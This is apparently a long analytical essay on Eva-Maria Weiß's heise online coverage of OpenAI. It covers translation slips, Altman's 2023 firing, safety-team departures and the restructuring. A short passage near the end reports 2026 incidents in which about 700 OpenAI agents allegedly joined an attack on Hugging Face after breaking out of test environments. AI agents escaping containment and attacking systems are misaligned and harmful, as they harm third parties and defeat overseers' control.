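# Eva-Maria Weiß's reporting on OpenAI for heise online

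## Who Eva-Maria Weiß is and how her OpenAI articles are made

Eva-Maria Weiß is a journalist who writes about artificial intelligence companies for heise online, a German technology news site. She regularly covers OpenAI, the San Francisco company that makes ChatGPT. Her articles follow the disputes over who runs it, the departure of employees who worked on safety, its conversion from a nonprofit lab into a business that investors can own, and its growing market power. Most are short and relay American reporting to German readers, with some explanation and a little comment. Heise also publishes them in English translation.

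### OpenAI up to ChatGPT

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. Its original purpose was to benefit society by making its findings public and free of royalties, according to an essay from The Fletcher School, the international affairs school of Tufts University. Developing AI models required more money than that arrangement could bring in, so in 2019 OpenAI, under its chief executive Sam Altman, created a for-profit subsidiary. Investors could earn a limited return, while the nonprofit's board kept control. Microsoft initially invested $1 billion.

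OpenAI was known mainly to specialists until it released ChatGPT in November 2022 and became famous within weeks. Microsoft remained its main investor, and heise online's *OpenAI receives fresh money from Microsoft, Nvidia & Co* estimates that it had probably invested about $14 billion by autumn 2024. OpenAI's declared goal has always been artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Its ownership has since changed. According to heise online's *OpenAI completes restructuring for profit focus, Microsoft shares jump*, the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, holds 26 percent of the company, one percentage point less than Microsoft.

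### heise online and its readers

heise online belongs to a family-owned publishing group in Hanover that started in 1949 with address books and telephone directories. Its computer journalism came later, and the best-known part of it is the magazine c't. On its page for advertisers, heise online calls itself one of the leading providers of German-language high-tech news and counts 31.6 million visits, presumably per month. Its editors publish seven days a week and draw on the expertise of c't and its sister magazines.

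heise online covers a broad mix of subjects. On one day around the start of April 2026, its English front page carried stories about rising memory prices, malware in a JavaScript package, a licence dispute over an office suite, a five-euro loudspeaker from Ikea, and a $122 billion funding round at OpenAI. OpenAI is one of dozens of running stories on the site, and many of the others concern things that readers install, patch or buy.

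heise's figures on its readers cover people who make decisions in business and public administration. They come from heise online's *LAE 2024* (2025), a brochure that presents results from an annual German survey of managers, senior civil servants, business owners and professionals. The 7,840 respondents stand for about 3.1 million people, and heise online reached 368,000 of those. (For 2026 its advertising page gives 388,000.) The typical member of this group is 47, and nine in ten are men. Only 16 percent work in the IT and telecommunications industry, yet 83 percent have a say in what their organisation buys in that field. Of those buyers, 45 percent planned to spend money on AI software within twelve months, a share 59 percent above the survey's benchmark.

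heise uses the brochure to sell advertising, so it has every reason to make its readers look like good customers, and the survey leaves out the students and hobbyists who surely read the site too. Still, the figures suggest why OpenAI's internal affairs get so much space on a site about hardware and software. For many of these readers OpenAI is a possible supplier. Who controls it, and whether it can cover its costs, are practical questions for someone about to sign a contract.

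### The initials (emw)

Weiß's OpenAI articles don't give her job title, and most don't give her name. They end with the initials (emw). The evidence that these are hers comes from an opinion piece of April 2025. *Self-preferencing in big tech* compares OpenAI's expansion with that of Meta and Google. Its introduction names Weiß as the author of the analysis, and the piece ends with (emw).

This shows that the initials (emw) are Weiß's, but heise's articles do not explain whether such initials identify the writer of a text or the editor who checked it and is responsible for it. She could have been both for the April 2025 analysis. When an article ends in (emw) and has no byline, it is safe to say only that she wrote it, edited it, or did both.

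The initials (emw) are a more reliable sign that Weiß wrote an article than its subject or wording, because her colleagues write many of heise's reports on OpenAI and background passages are reused from one article to the next. For example, heise online's *Investments are donations*, an (emw) report of September 2024, explains that any surplus above the investors' permitted return goes automatically to the nonprofit, and adds that Mozilla has a similar structure. Both sentences also appear, almost word for word, in heise online's *OpenAI wants to shed its non-profit status*, which draws on the Wall Street Journal and Reuters. Weiß may have worked on both articles, or a colleague may have reused the paragraph, which is ordinary practice on a site that covers the same company every few days.

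heise seems freer with full names where a text argues a position. On the front page of April 2026, the teaser for a piece about a leak of Anthropic's source code named Moritz Förster as the person making the argument, and another named Sebastian Springer in the same way. *Self-preferencing in big tech* fits that pattern.

### Short reports and signed analyses

Weiß's short reports take about three minutes to read and start from an American outlet's reporting. The June 2024 article *OpenAI* is typical. It reports that Altman has told shareholders the company could become profit-oriented and leave the control of the nonprofit board. Weiß quotes a spokesperson's reply to Reuters that the nonprofit "is core to our mission and will continue to exist". Weiß herself adds that continued existence does not mean the organisation "will retain the same control". The rest of the article covers earlier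 disputes at the company and explains American legal terms such as "public charity".

Reuters's report was about control, but the spokesperson replied with a promise about survival. Without Weiß's one sentence of comment, her summary would have given German readers the reassurance without pointing out the evasion.

Weiß's articles on OpenAI draw on other outlets' reporting. Reuters got the answer from OpenAI in June 2024. Fortune got the one that appears in *Investments are donations*, which also relies on The Information, a subscription news site that covers technology companies. *OpenAI sees itself at a competitive disadvantage* covers OpenAI's complaint to the European Union about its larger rivals, which Bloomberg reported in October 2025. Bloomberg also asked the European Commission for comment. Weiß names the outlet in each case, but a heise report based on a Bloomberg story does not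 independently confirm that story.

Weiß's additions come largely from public pages. For *Investments are donations*, she used OpenAI's website, where a notice advised investors to think of their money as a donation. For the article on the EU complaint, she used an earlier OpenAI blog post that described Google's hold on data in much sharper terms. These additions are easy to check and give German readers more than a summary of the agency copy would.

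The background paragraphs are less dependable, since no other outlet's reporting supports them. The June 2024 report describes "OpenAI Inc." as a limited liability company that does the research under a separate body called "OpenAI Nonprofit". Three months later, *Investments are donations* describes OpenAI Inc. as the nonprofit itself, with a for-profit subsidiary beneath it. The second account is correct, since OpenAI, Inc. is the charity founded in 2015. The first article correctly places a charity above a business but misnames the charity.

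*Self-preferencing in big tech* is a different kind of text, an argument that takes about five minutes to read. Weiß argues that OpenAI, by planning a social network and hardware around its own AI, is imitating the conduct that has landed Meta and Google in court. She draws on several sources rather than a single news report. After going through the Meta and Google cases in turn, she cites an analysis of ChatGPT's popularity by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and a remark by Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, about wanting to see Google dance. She returns to the remark in the closing lines, observing that Google "doesn't have to dance yet" and, unlike OpenAI, has no money worries.

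A reader can check the June 2024 report by asking whether Reuters had the story right and whether Weiß passed it on accurately. Most of the facts in the analysis were already public, so the reader should instead judge whether a company that is still planning a social network really resembles one that bought Instagram and WhatsApp.

heise does not keep the forms strictly apart, though. In the article on the EU complaint, Bloomberg's news takes up roughly the first half. Much of the rest is Weiß's own observation, including the pointed one that OpenAI tries to hold users on its platform by the same means it objects to in others. That article has no byline and no label to announce an analysis. It opens as news, and the reader has to notice unaided where the comment takes over.

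### Translation and the word "Sicherheit"

Weiß's articles appear first in German. According to a note at the foot of the English versions, heise translated them "with technical assistance" and editors reviewed them before publication. The note doesn't name a tool, but it most likely refers to machine translation, and the wording of the articles supports this. In *Investments are donations*, OpenAI wants to "cut off the non-profit braid", which is meaningless in English but echoes a German idiom in which cutting off an old braid means getting rid of an outdated custom. *Self-preferencing in big tech* opens with "Everything once, please", which looks like *einmal alles, bitte*, something a customer might say to order the whole menu. The article on the EU complaint calls OpenAI the world's "most considered" start-up, where the German presumably had a word for "most closely watched".

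Slips like these are harmless because the reader can see that something has gone wrong, but others are harder to spot. The June 2024 report opens with the line that Altman "is said to have told shareholders" about his plans. German journalists routinely mark a second-hand claim with the verb *soll*, which dictionaries translate as "is said to". The German verb is a neutral attribution, close to "reportedly", so Weiß probably did not intend the English phrase to sound slightly like gossip.

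Translation can also change quotations. In June 2024 OpenAI's spokesperson said the nonprofit was "core to our mission". In September, heise online quoted a spokeswoman as telling Fortune that it was "at the heart of our mission", in a sentence that was otherwise nearly the same. Most likely, OpenAI repeated a stock phrase in English, heise translated it into German, and the translation back into English changed the wording slightly. The meaning is the same here, but quotations in heise's English edition may not be the speaker's exact words, so the American original is the text to use when exact wording matters.

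The most consequential case is the German noun *Sicherheit*, which covers both "safety", the avoidance of harm, and "security", protection against attack. AI companies have separate staff for each. Security staff keep intruders out of the company's computers, while safety staff try to ensure that the AI itself does no damage. Some of OpenAI's safety staff worked on "AGI safety", which Fortune (2024) describes as techniques for ensuring that a future AGI poses no catastrophic or even existential danger.

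The English text of the June 2024 report uses "security" for all of this. heise online writes that OpenAI disbanded its "security department", calls the departing Jan Leike a "security researcher", and reports former employees' complaint that "security plays no role" in the company's work. An English-speaking reader could easily conclude that OpenAI had dismissed the people who guard its servers. The department was the Superalignment team, which OpenAI formed in 2023 to work out how to control AI more capable than people. The Next Web reports that OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024 after its two leaders, Leike and co-founder Ilya Sutskever, left. Leike himself complained, in English, that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products".

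A translator would naturally turn Leike's "safety culture" into *Sicherheitskultur*. The same word appeared on heise's front page in April 2026, in a notice for a webcast about protecting companies from phishing and AI-assisted attacks. There it meant "security culture", as it usually would on a site whose readers look after computer networks. Readers of the original German therefore have to work out from context which meaning is intended. Translation software trained on a lot of IT news will tend to choose "security", which will be right in most heise articles, but the reviewing editors should have caught the exceptions. It would be unfair to treat the mistranslation as a sign that Weiß misunderstood the subject, since *Sicherheit* is the correct German word for what Leike did.

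The body that the June 2024 report calls a "security committee" is OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which OpenAI says oversees both safety and security practices across the whole organisation. heise's version of the name leaves out "safety", which is what the former employees were complaining about.

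## Sam Altman's firing and return, and the departure of safety researchers

On Friday 17 November 2023 the nonprofit's board fired Altman, saying only that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". Greg Brockman, the chairman, quit in solidarity, and Microsoft learned of the decision a minute before the public, according to Redmondmag's *Amid Executive Turmoil at OpenAI, Microsoft Poaches Altman for 'AI Research Team'*. The directors put chief technology officer Mira Murati in charge. On Sunday, after talks about Altman's return had failed, they replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch, and within hours Microsoft hired Altman and Brockman. Employees threatened to follow them unless the board resigned and reinstated Altman; 738 of 770 signed, according to ITPro's *Sam Altman makes triumphant return to OpenAI after days of chaos*.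 By Wednesday 22 November Altman had his job back. *Sam Altman returns as OpenAI CEO* (Gordon, 2023) reported that Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, and the economist Larry Summers had joined the board. Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora, was the only director to stay on.

German-language searches turn up no article by Weiß from the days of Altman's firing and return. Her fullest account of the crisis is four paragraphs in her June 2024 heise online report on Altman's plans for a new legal structure. Nearly every sentence in those paragraphs contains a claim that other sources can confirm or correct.

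### Why the board fired Altman

Weiß starts from a "long-standing dispute" over the company's direction and adds that the dismissal "is also said to have been about differing views". Much of the press had assumed this from the start. Redmondmag relayed reports that the directors, and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever in particular, distrusted Altman's full-speed approach to AI. In May 2024, heise online's *OpenAI's co-founder and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever leaves the company*, by a colleague of Weiß's who signs as (are), mentioned another theory, an alleged breakthrough towards AGI. Weiß was more specific in September, when she wrote in heise online's *OpenAI founds independent body* that the dismissal was reportedly related to "the issue of security at the company".

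The people involved described it differently. Shear wrote on 20 November that the board "did *not* remove Sam over any specific disagreement on safety". He had an interest in saying so, since he had just taken the job and wanted to reassure staff that the company would go on selling its models. But Helen Toner, a director who voted for the firing, had no such interest and also denied that a technical advance had frightened the board. *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired* (Hetzner, 2024) summarises her interview with The TED AI Show, in which she blamed years of dishonesty. She said that Altman had withheld information and in some cases lied outright, that the directors had learned of ChatGPT's launch on Twitter, and that Altman had not told them he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund and had given them inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes.

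Weiß reports little of this. She writes that Toner and Tasha McCauley, another former director, accuse Altman of a "difficult and manipulative management style", and that Toner speaks of a "toxic atmosphere". Toner did use that phrase, but ITPro's *Former OpenAI exec claims ‘toxic atmosphere’ and ‘outright lying’ prompted Altman coup* reports that she was relaying the complaints of two executives who had described "psychological abuse" to the board and supplied evidence. Weiß leaves the executives out, so the charge sounds like one director's impression. She also mentions something irregular in Altman's CV without naming a job or an incident, so readers can't check the claim.

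Weiß gives the most detail on the charge that Altman lied about Toner to force her off the board, and that "all of this happened after he didn't like a paper she had written". The paper, which Toner co-published in October 2023, compared OpenAI's approach to safety unfavourably with that of its competitor Anthropic. But Toner said in the same interview that the press had overplayed this episode, and that the directors were already seriously discussing Altman's dismissal when it happened. The charges Weiß omits are more relevant to her story. She was reporting that the nonprofit board might lose control of the company, and Toner's complaint was that the board had never been able to exercise that control properly because it could not rely on what Altman told it.

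Weiß also leaves out the new board's reply, which had already been published. Taylor and Summers replied in The Economist, where Toner and McCauley had made their case. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI board refutes allegations against CEO Sam Altman by former board members*, they relied on a review they had commissioned from the law firm WilmerHale, which conducted dozens of interviews and examined more than 30,000 documents. The lawyers concluded that the old board had not fired Altman over concerns about product safety, the pace of development, finances or statements to investors. Taylor and Summers also pointed out that the model underlying ChatGPT had been available for eight months and that OpenAI had released the chatbot as a research project.

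The last point is fair, since few people inside the company expected ChatGPT to matter much. The rest of the reply is weaker. It refutes the idea that the directors panicked over dangerous AI, which Toner had also rejected, but it does not settle whether Altman misled them. OpenAI had not published the full review, as Toner complained, so outsiders could not see what the lawyers concluded about that. Taylor and Summers also wrote that they had found Altman highly forthcoming in six months of almost daily contact, but that contact came after the crisis, when he had strong reason to be careful.

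Later accounts give Toner's version more support. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* summarises an excerpt, published in 2025, from a book by Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey. According to insiders, Altman told the board in winter 2022 that OpenAI and Microsoft's joint safety committee had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4, which OpenAI was then preparing. Toner later learned that the committee had approved only one. Altman also failed to mention that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without the committee's approval. The Startup Fund was worth $175 million, though Altman maintained that he did not benefit from it.

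If Hagey's sources are right, Weiß's September sentence about "security" is partly true. The directors had stopped believing what Altman told them, some of which concerned safety checks, but they were not arguing with him about how dangerous AI is. This is compatible with Shear's statement, which ruled out only a specific disagreement on safety.

In Hagey's account, Murati and Sutskever both helped Toner document Altman's conduct, then signed the letter demanding his return. Murati was also among the executives who gave the directors 30 minutes to explain themselves or resign, or the management team would leave. In May 2026, testimony and exhibits from Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman drew new attention to her role and revealed more about that weekend, according to AInauten News' *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* (2026).

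### The staff revolt and Microsoft's offer

Weiß writes that "all employees" threatened to resign because they feared OpenAI would lose importance without Altman. About 96 percent signed the threat, so "all" is only a slight exaggeration. Their motive is harder to establish, because Weiß's explanation comes from Toner, one of the directors they were rebelling against. The signatories themselves called the directors "incapable of overseeing OpenAI" and said they lacked competence and judgement. The board had made that easy to believe by refusing to explain the firing, even to senior managers.

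Weiß adds that Microsoft "immediately offered Altman a job" and that OpenAI depended on its money. But the offer came two days after the firing, when the talks about his return had broken down. Weiß omits the more important detail that, according to the staff letter, Microsoft had promised a post to every OpenAI employee who wanted one. The promise let employees threaten to leave at little risk to themselves, and the directors faced the prospect of governing a company without staff. Redmondmag also mentions an alleged plan among investors to have Microsoft withhold the credits that paid for OpenAI's use of its cloud.

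The passage ends with Toner and McCauley's call for state regulation in place of self-regulation. Weiß reports this correctly but leaves out their argument. They wrote that if any company could have governed itself, it would have been OpenAI, and concluded that self-governance "cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives". November 2023 is an obvious example, since the board used its strongest power and within five days most of its members had lost their seats. Taylor and Summers replied that OpenAI was itself working for effective regulation, and mentioned Altman's seat on an advisory committee to the US Department of Homeland Security.

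### Why Leike and Sutskever left

Weiß writes that Sutskever and Jan Leike "did not comment further on the reasons for their departure". OpenAI disbanded the Superalignment team, which had about 25 members, when they resigned in May 2024. Other safety staff remained, and later that month OpenAI (2024) still listed separate heads for preparedness, safety systems and alignment science.

The statement about reasons is wrong in Leike's case. He had explained himself in a series of posts on X on 17 May 2024, and another heise journalist, who signs as (bme), had reported them in heise online's *AGI*. Leike wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" for months and had lacked computing power for its research. He thought that OpenAI was paying too little attention to the safety and social effects of more powerful models. (bme) added, from the Financial Times and TechCrunch, that the company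 had promised the team 20 percent of its computing resources and had often turned down requests for a fraction of that. (The English version speaks of Leike's "dismissal", probably because the German *Kündigung* can mean either a resignation or a sacking.)

*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) gives the fullest account of the dispute. When OpenAI announced the team in July 2023, it committed "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Kahn that it never received anything close to this. One of them said nobody had defined the pledge, which could have meant 20 percent each year, 5 percent a year for four years, or very little until the last year. Researchers could request extra graphics processors (the chips that train and run AI models) between quarterly budgets, but managers routinely rejected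 the team's requests. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions.

Weiß's article includes only the unnamed former employees' complaint, which is sweeping and easy to dismiss. It leaves out Leike's narrower complaint, which was more damaging because it concerned a public promise that included a specific figure.

The same reader would also miss the connection between the firing and the end of the team. Weiß introduces Sutskever as a co-founder who resigned, but doesn't mention that he had sat on the board, voted to fire Altman and told him the news. Sutskever never returned to work after Altman's reinstatement, and Kahn's sources said this left the team without the only member influential enough to get it computing power. Five of them said the shortages worsened after November. A sixth disagreed, saying the team had faced shortages from the beginning, so the crisis may have aggravated the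 problem without causing it.

Weiß was more careful about Sutskever's reasons for leaving than one of her colleagues. His farewell message praised Altman's leadership and mentioned a new project that meant a lot to him. Yet in heise online's *OpenAI co-founder wants to create "secure superintelligence"*, also from June 2024, a journalist signing as (olb) stated as fact that he had left because he feared commercial interests would take precedence over safety. That may well be true, but the article gives no source.

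Silence from a former OpenAI employee was weak evidence at that time anyway, because Kahn reports that people leaving the company had to sign an agreement not to criticise it or forfeit shares they had already earned. Altman said he had not known of the provision and that OpenAI had never enforced it. heise online covered the matter elsewhere, though not always reliably. In a report on whistleblowers' complaint to the US stock market regulator, it explains "disparagement" as the disclosure of information, when the word means speaking ill of someone.

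### Who chaired the safety committee

Weiß writes that "Sam Altman then took the helm of a newly established security committee", but he did not chair it. OpenAI's announcement of 28 May 2024 names Taylor as chair and says he led the committee with three other directors: D'Angelo, the lawyer Nicole Seligman and Altman. The mistake was common. Morris (2024), for example, opened *OpenAI announces new safety board after angering employees* by reporting that Altman would lead a new team "with the same charge" as the old one.

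The Superalignment team had researched how to control future AI, while the committee had 90 days to review OpenAI's existing safeguards and advise the full board. The order of Weiß's sentences likewise suggests that the committee replaced the team, though their work differed. There was still reason to object to Altman's place on the committee, because he was helping to assess the precautions of a company he ran and also sat on the board that received the advice.

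In September 2024 OpenAI reorganised the committee. OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) names Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, as chair, and D'Angelo, Seligman and the retired general Paul Nakasone as the other members. Altman was no longer on the committee, which Morris (2024) treated as the main news in *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI’s new safety board*. Weiß's *OpenAI founds independent body* lists the same four people but doesn't mention that Altman has left, leaving readers who remembered her June article to notice his absence themselves.

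She also misreads some details. She writes that the committee "will have 90 days to act" on safety concerns, but the 90 days were the length of the review it had just finished. She says OpenAI must submit new models to US authorities before releasing them, but the company's post mentions only agreements to collaborate on research with the American and British AI safety institutes.

Her main criticism is a good one, though. OpenAI called the committee independent, but Weiß points out that all its members also sit on the company's board. She compares it with Meta's Oversight Board, which rules on disputed Facebook and Instagram posts and whose members hold no other position at Meta. The comparison is imperfect, because OpenAI's committee can delay the release of a model, while Meta's panel cannot hold back a product. But Kolter and the other three were independent only of OpenAI's management,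 and they still shared responsibility for the company whose releases they might have to stop.

### Later departures and the incidents of 2026

Weiß returned to the departures in autumn 2024 in *Ex-OpenAI CTO Mira Murati founds her own AI startup*. She notes that Murati gave no reason for leaving, reports that people generally assumed the planned restructuring was the reason, and says that many former colleagues had gone to Anthropic or to Sutskever's new company, Safe Superintelligence. She mentions Murati's role in the 2023 crisis only by saying that she was interim CEO. She also counts D'Angelo among OpenAI's remaining founders, although a month earlier she had written that he joined the board in 2018, three years after the founding.

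In May 2024 OpenAI named five technical and policy experts to advise its safety committee, among them John Schulman, who was taking over Leike's field of research, and Lilian Weng, the head of safety systems. Both had left by about November, according to heise online's *Greg Brockman returns to the helm of OpenAI*, by a colleague of Weiß who signs as (mki). Weng's successor, Johannes Heidecke, left in 2026, when OpenAI placed its safety teams under a vice president for research and safety. The Next Web counts this as the second such merger in less than two years. The committee still exists, and in 2026 the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, who had led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021, to its board, partly to strengthen the committee's work.

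No (emw) article on OpenAI's safety incidents of 2026 has turned up. heise covered them, but its social media posts about the articles don't name an author. heise online's *OpenAI-Abschlussbericht* (2026) covers a July attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. About 700 of OpenAI's agents, AI programs that carry out tasks on their own, took part. The incident was both a failure of AI safety and a break-in, so it fits both meanings of *Sicherheit*, safety and security. heise's summary stresses that risky behaviour had already appeared in training and that staff had not passed the warning signs far enough up the company. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) likewise reports, from OpenAI's own technical account, that the company had failed to act on signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments.

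The other post, heise online's *OpenAI feuert drei Mitarbeiter nach KI-Enthüllungen* (2026), announced on 2 October that OpenAI had fired three employees after revelations about its AI. It calls the AI's behaviour *Eskapaden* (roughly "antics"), a rather light word for something that, according to the post, had stoked fear of the technology.

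## OpenAI's change from nonprofit control to a profit-oriented company

When Altman returned in November 2023, the nonprofit's board still had the legal power to fire him again. Seven months later he told shareholders that OpenAI might end the nonprofit's control. Weiß followed the plan in three articles. In June 2024 she mentioned a "for-profit benefit corporation" as one of several possible new forms and concluded that the nonprofit would mainly lose control over research and development. In *Investments are donations*, published about September 2024, she cited a Fortune report that Altman had told staff to expect the change the following year because OpenAI had outgrown its structure. About a year later, in *Alliance against the restructuring of OpenAI*, she drew on the Wall Street Journal to describe the groups trying to stop it.

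OpenAI had already dropped the most contested part of its plan by the time the third article appeared, though its readers could easily miss this. To understand what OpenAI dropped and what it kept, readers need to know the old structure, which Weiß partly explains.

### Who controlled whom

OpenAI, Inc., the charity, was at the top of the structure, with its board of directors. According to TechRepublic's *How OpenAI’s Corporate Structure Works and Why Changing It Matters*, the charity wholly owned a management company, OpenAI GP LLC, and controlled the business through it. Employees, investors and the charity held interests in a separate holding company, which owned most of the business itself, OpenAI Global, LLC. Microsoft had a minority claim on the profits. An investor could therefore put in billions without gaining any say over who ran OpenAI.

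The business also had a contractual duty to the charity's purpose. Not For Private Gain, a campaign against the restructuring, quotes the clause in the operating agreement under which the duty to the mission and to OpenAI's charter would "take precedence over any obligation to generate a profit". Weiß doesn't mention this clause, though it is the part of the old arrangement that changes most under a public benefit corporation.

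Weiß's June 2024 article called the business by the charity's name, but her September version matches the account in OpenAI (2025). In June she probably attached the right legal form to the wrong name, since the operating companies were LLCs. She also inferred from the registration that the business was a "small company", but an American LLC can be any size.

Weiß makes a smaller error in the September article by calling the subsidiary OpenAI LP, its name in 2019, although it had since been renamed OpenAI Global, LLC. Her colleague (axk) used the newer name in a parallel report for heise online, but the English version of that report mistakenly puts the subsidiary in charge of the nonprofit.

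### Capped returns and the donation warning

OpenAI called the subsidiary it created in 2019 a "capped-profit" company. Investors and employees could earn a return up to a fixed limit, and anything above the limit belonged to the nonprofit.

In a hypothetical example, an investor puts in $10 million under a cap of ten times the investment, and so can receive at most $100 million. If the investor's share of the profits comes to $60 million, the investor keeps it all. If the share comes to $400 million, the investor keeps $100 million and the other $300 million goes to the nonprofit. With ordinary shares, the investor would keep all $400 million.

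So the cap mattered only if OpenAI became enormously profitable. Weiß explains the surplus correctly but doesn't show how far away it was. Her colleague (nen) gave figures from the Wall Street Journal in heise's *OpenAI negotiates position in for-profit model with investor Microsoft*. The earliest investors, among them Khosla Ventures and LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman, were entitled to the first $194 million of distributed profit. Of the next $17.3 billion, Microsoft would get 75 percent, or about $13 billion, and employees and the first investors would share the rest. The nonprofit therefore had no share in roughly the first $17.5 billion of distributed profit, and OpenAI was losing money.

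These claims also show what is wrong with the headline "Investments are donations". Donors give money away, whereas OpenAI's investors had contracts that set the order in which they would receive profits. OpenAI actually wrote that it would be wise to view an investment "in the spirit of a donation", because it was hard to know "what role money will play in a post-AGI world". Weiß finds this funny, with some reason. She remarks that OpenAI is not known for humility, and shows that the apparently humble warning rests on the assumption that the company may build something that makes money obsolete.

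She goes too far when she says that the possibility of OpenAI failing or never making a profit is not the reason for the warning. By her own account, the notice also included warnings that the risk was high and that investors could lose everything, which surely cover ordinary failure. The warning was also useful in practice, because the operating agreement let the board put the mission ahead of returns, and an investor who had read the warning would find it hard to complain afterwards.

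According to (nen), investors who put in $6.6 billion at the end of September 2024 made it a condition that OpenAI give up its nonprofit status within two years. Otherwise they could demand their money back or try to negotiate a larger stake. The amount OpenAI expected to need had grown since it designed the cap. In December 2024, OpenAI recalled estimating in 2019 that building AGI would cost on the order of $10 billion. In May 2025, Altman wrote of hundreds of billions, and eventually perhaps trillions.

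### Nonprofit status and fair use

Weiß ends *Investments are donations* with a point that none of the American reports she cites seems to have prompted. OpenAI trains its models on copyrighted works and defends this as "fair use", the rule in American law that permits some copying without the owner's consent. She wonders whether its nonprofit status plays a part in that defence. (The English text says it is "questionable" whether it does, which sounds like doubt. The German was probably *fraglich ist*, which can simply introduce an open question.)

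The question is reasonable, but her account of the law is too generous to OpenAI. She describes fair use as a set of exceptions for copying that serves the common good. American courts weigh four factors: the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, how much of it was copied, and the effect on the market for the original. They can consider public benefit, but it doesn't decide the question by itself. Nonprofit status is relevant to the first factor because the statute distinguishes commercial use from nonprofit educational use. That distinction would have helped OpenAI more in 2015, when it was a research laboratory, than in 2024, when it sold ChatGPT subscriptions through a for-profit subsidiary. Nonprofit control of the group didn't make ChatGPT less commercial, so the restructuring probably changed little about whether OpenAI's copying was fair use.

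Weiß was right that the matter was unsettled, and it still is. Patton (2026) reports in *US Appeals Court Reopens News Outlets' Copyright Suit Against OpenAI* that on 4 December 2026 an American appeals court revived a lawsuit in which the news sites Raw Story and AlterNet accuse OpenAI of copyright infringement.

### The plan as it stood in September 2025

OpenAI first published details of its plan in December 2024. A public benefit corporation would run the business, and the nonprofit would pursue charitable projects in areas such as health, education and science. The nonprofit would lose control, as Weiß had predicted in June. On 5 May 2025 OpenAI reversed course and said the nonprofit would continue to control the company. Fortune (2025) quoted Altman as saying that the board had decided this after hearing from civic leaders and talking to the attorneys general of California and Delaware.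 Ten days later OpenAI (2025) repeated the commitment in a letter to the Californian attorney general.

In the same announcement, Altman said OpenAI would drop the caps and move to "a normal capital structure where everyone has stock". He argued that the caps had made sense when one company seemed likely to dominate AGI, but didn't in a world with many competitors.

Four months later, Weiß opened *Alliance against the restructuring of OpenAI* by saying that OpenAI wanted to change from a nonprofit into a profit-oriented company. She mentioned continued nonprofit control only as "one compromise" in talks with regulators. Anyone relying on the article would have thought OpenAI was still fighting for a company free of the nonprofit. But on 11 September OpenAI had repeated that the nonprofit would keep control, and added that it would receive a stake worth more than $100 billion.

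Her caution has some merit, because the attorneys general had not yet approved anything and OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft was non-binding. Opponents also doubted that the charity's formal control would mean much in practice. Not For Private Gain objected that the new company's directors would no longer have a duty to put the charitable mission above investors' interests. This was the main dispute by September 2025, but Weiß doesn't explain it. She also reverses the hierarchy again by writing that OpenAI "controls" a charitable foundation, when the charity controlled OpenAI.

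Weiß is better on the consequences of failure. She warns that investors could demand their money back, which could delay OpenAI's data centres. Her warning fits the condition attached to the 2024 funding round.

The English version calls the attorneys general "public prosecutors", which makes the affair sound criminal. The wording most likely comes from the usual German term, *Generalstaatsanwalt*, which contains the word for prosecutor. In the United States, a state's attorney general also supervises charities and can go to court to protect their assets. Weiß correctly writes that the two offices could sue to stop the conversion or demand financial compensation for it. In her introduction, however, she lists them among the opponents who want OpenAI to remain a nonprofit, while in the body of the article the opponents are asking them to intervene.

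She adds that suicides allegedly linked to ChatGPT had made the two offices uneasy about how fast OpenAI released its products. (The translation has "security" once more, where she must mean safety.)

### The outcome of October 2025

OpenAI completed the restructuring on 28 October 2025. The business became OpenAI Group PBC, a public benefit corporation under the renamed OpenAI Foundation. A colleague of Weiß's who signs as (mho) reported this for heise online, writing that it had long been clear the nonprofit would keep its influence, because the attorneys general had pushed for that. Weiß's article of a few weeks earlier lacks this background.

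| Holder | Share of OpenAI Group at closing |
|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | 26 percent |
| Microsoft | about 27 percent |
| Current and former employees, other investors | 47 percent |

The Foundation owns 26 percent of the company, but OpenAI says its control comes from special rights to appoint every company director and replace them at any time, which only the Foundation holds. The weak point is that the two boards overlap, so a decision to overrule the company would fall mostly to people who also sit on its board. At closing, seven of the Foundation's eight directors, including Altman, were also company directors. The exception was Zico Kolter, chair of the safety committee, who attended company board meetings as a non-voting observer. A second Foundation director was due to be off the company's board within a year.

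Becoming a public benefit corporation also changes the directors' duties. Heise's *OpenAI publishes details of future for-profit structure*, by (nen), explains that such a company takes account of its owners' financial interests, the people its business affects and its stated public purpose, and gives Patagonia and Ben & Jerry's as examples. In June 2024, Weiß described it more briefly as a profit-oriented company that still aims to serve society. Her description is accurate but leaves out a change in priorities. Under the old contract the mission outranked profit, while directors of a public benefit corporation normally balance the two. The attorneys general obtained an important exception under which OpenAI's directors may consider only the mission on questions of safety and security.

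In *Built to benefit everyone*, Taylor (2025) acknowledged that OpenAI had made several changes after nearly a year of talks with the two offices. The safety committee stayed with the Foundation, whereas the nonprofit in the original plan had no explicit connection to AI safety, as Not For Private Gain points out. The campaign also cites a warning from Delaware's attorney general, Kathleen Jennings, that her office is "not shy to go into the courtroom".

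The nonprofit exchanged its claim on everything above the caps for ordinary shares worth about $130 billion and a warrant, which is a right to receive more shares later. The warrant pays out only if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. Since the $130 billion stake was 26 percent of the company, the whole company was worth about $500 billion, and a tenfold rise would bring it to about $5 trillion if the number of shares stays the same. The warrant restores a little of the old idea that the public should benefit most if OpenAI succeeds beyond all expectation. The size of the payout is hard to estimate because OpenAI promises only "significant additional equity".

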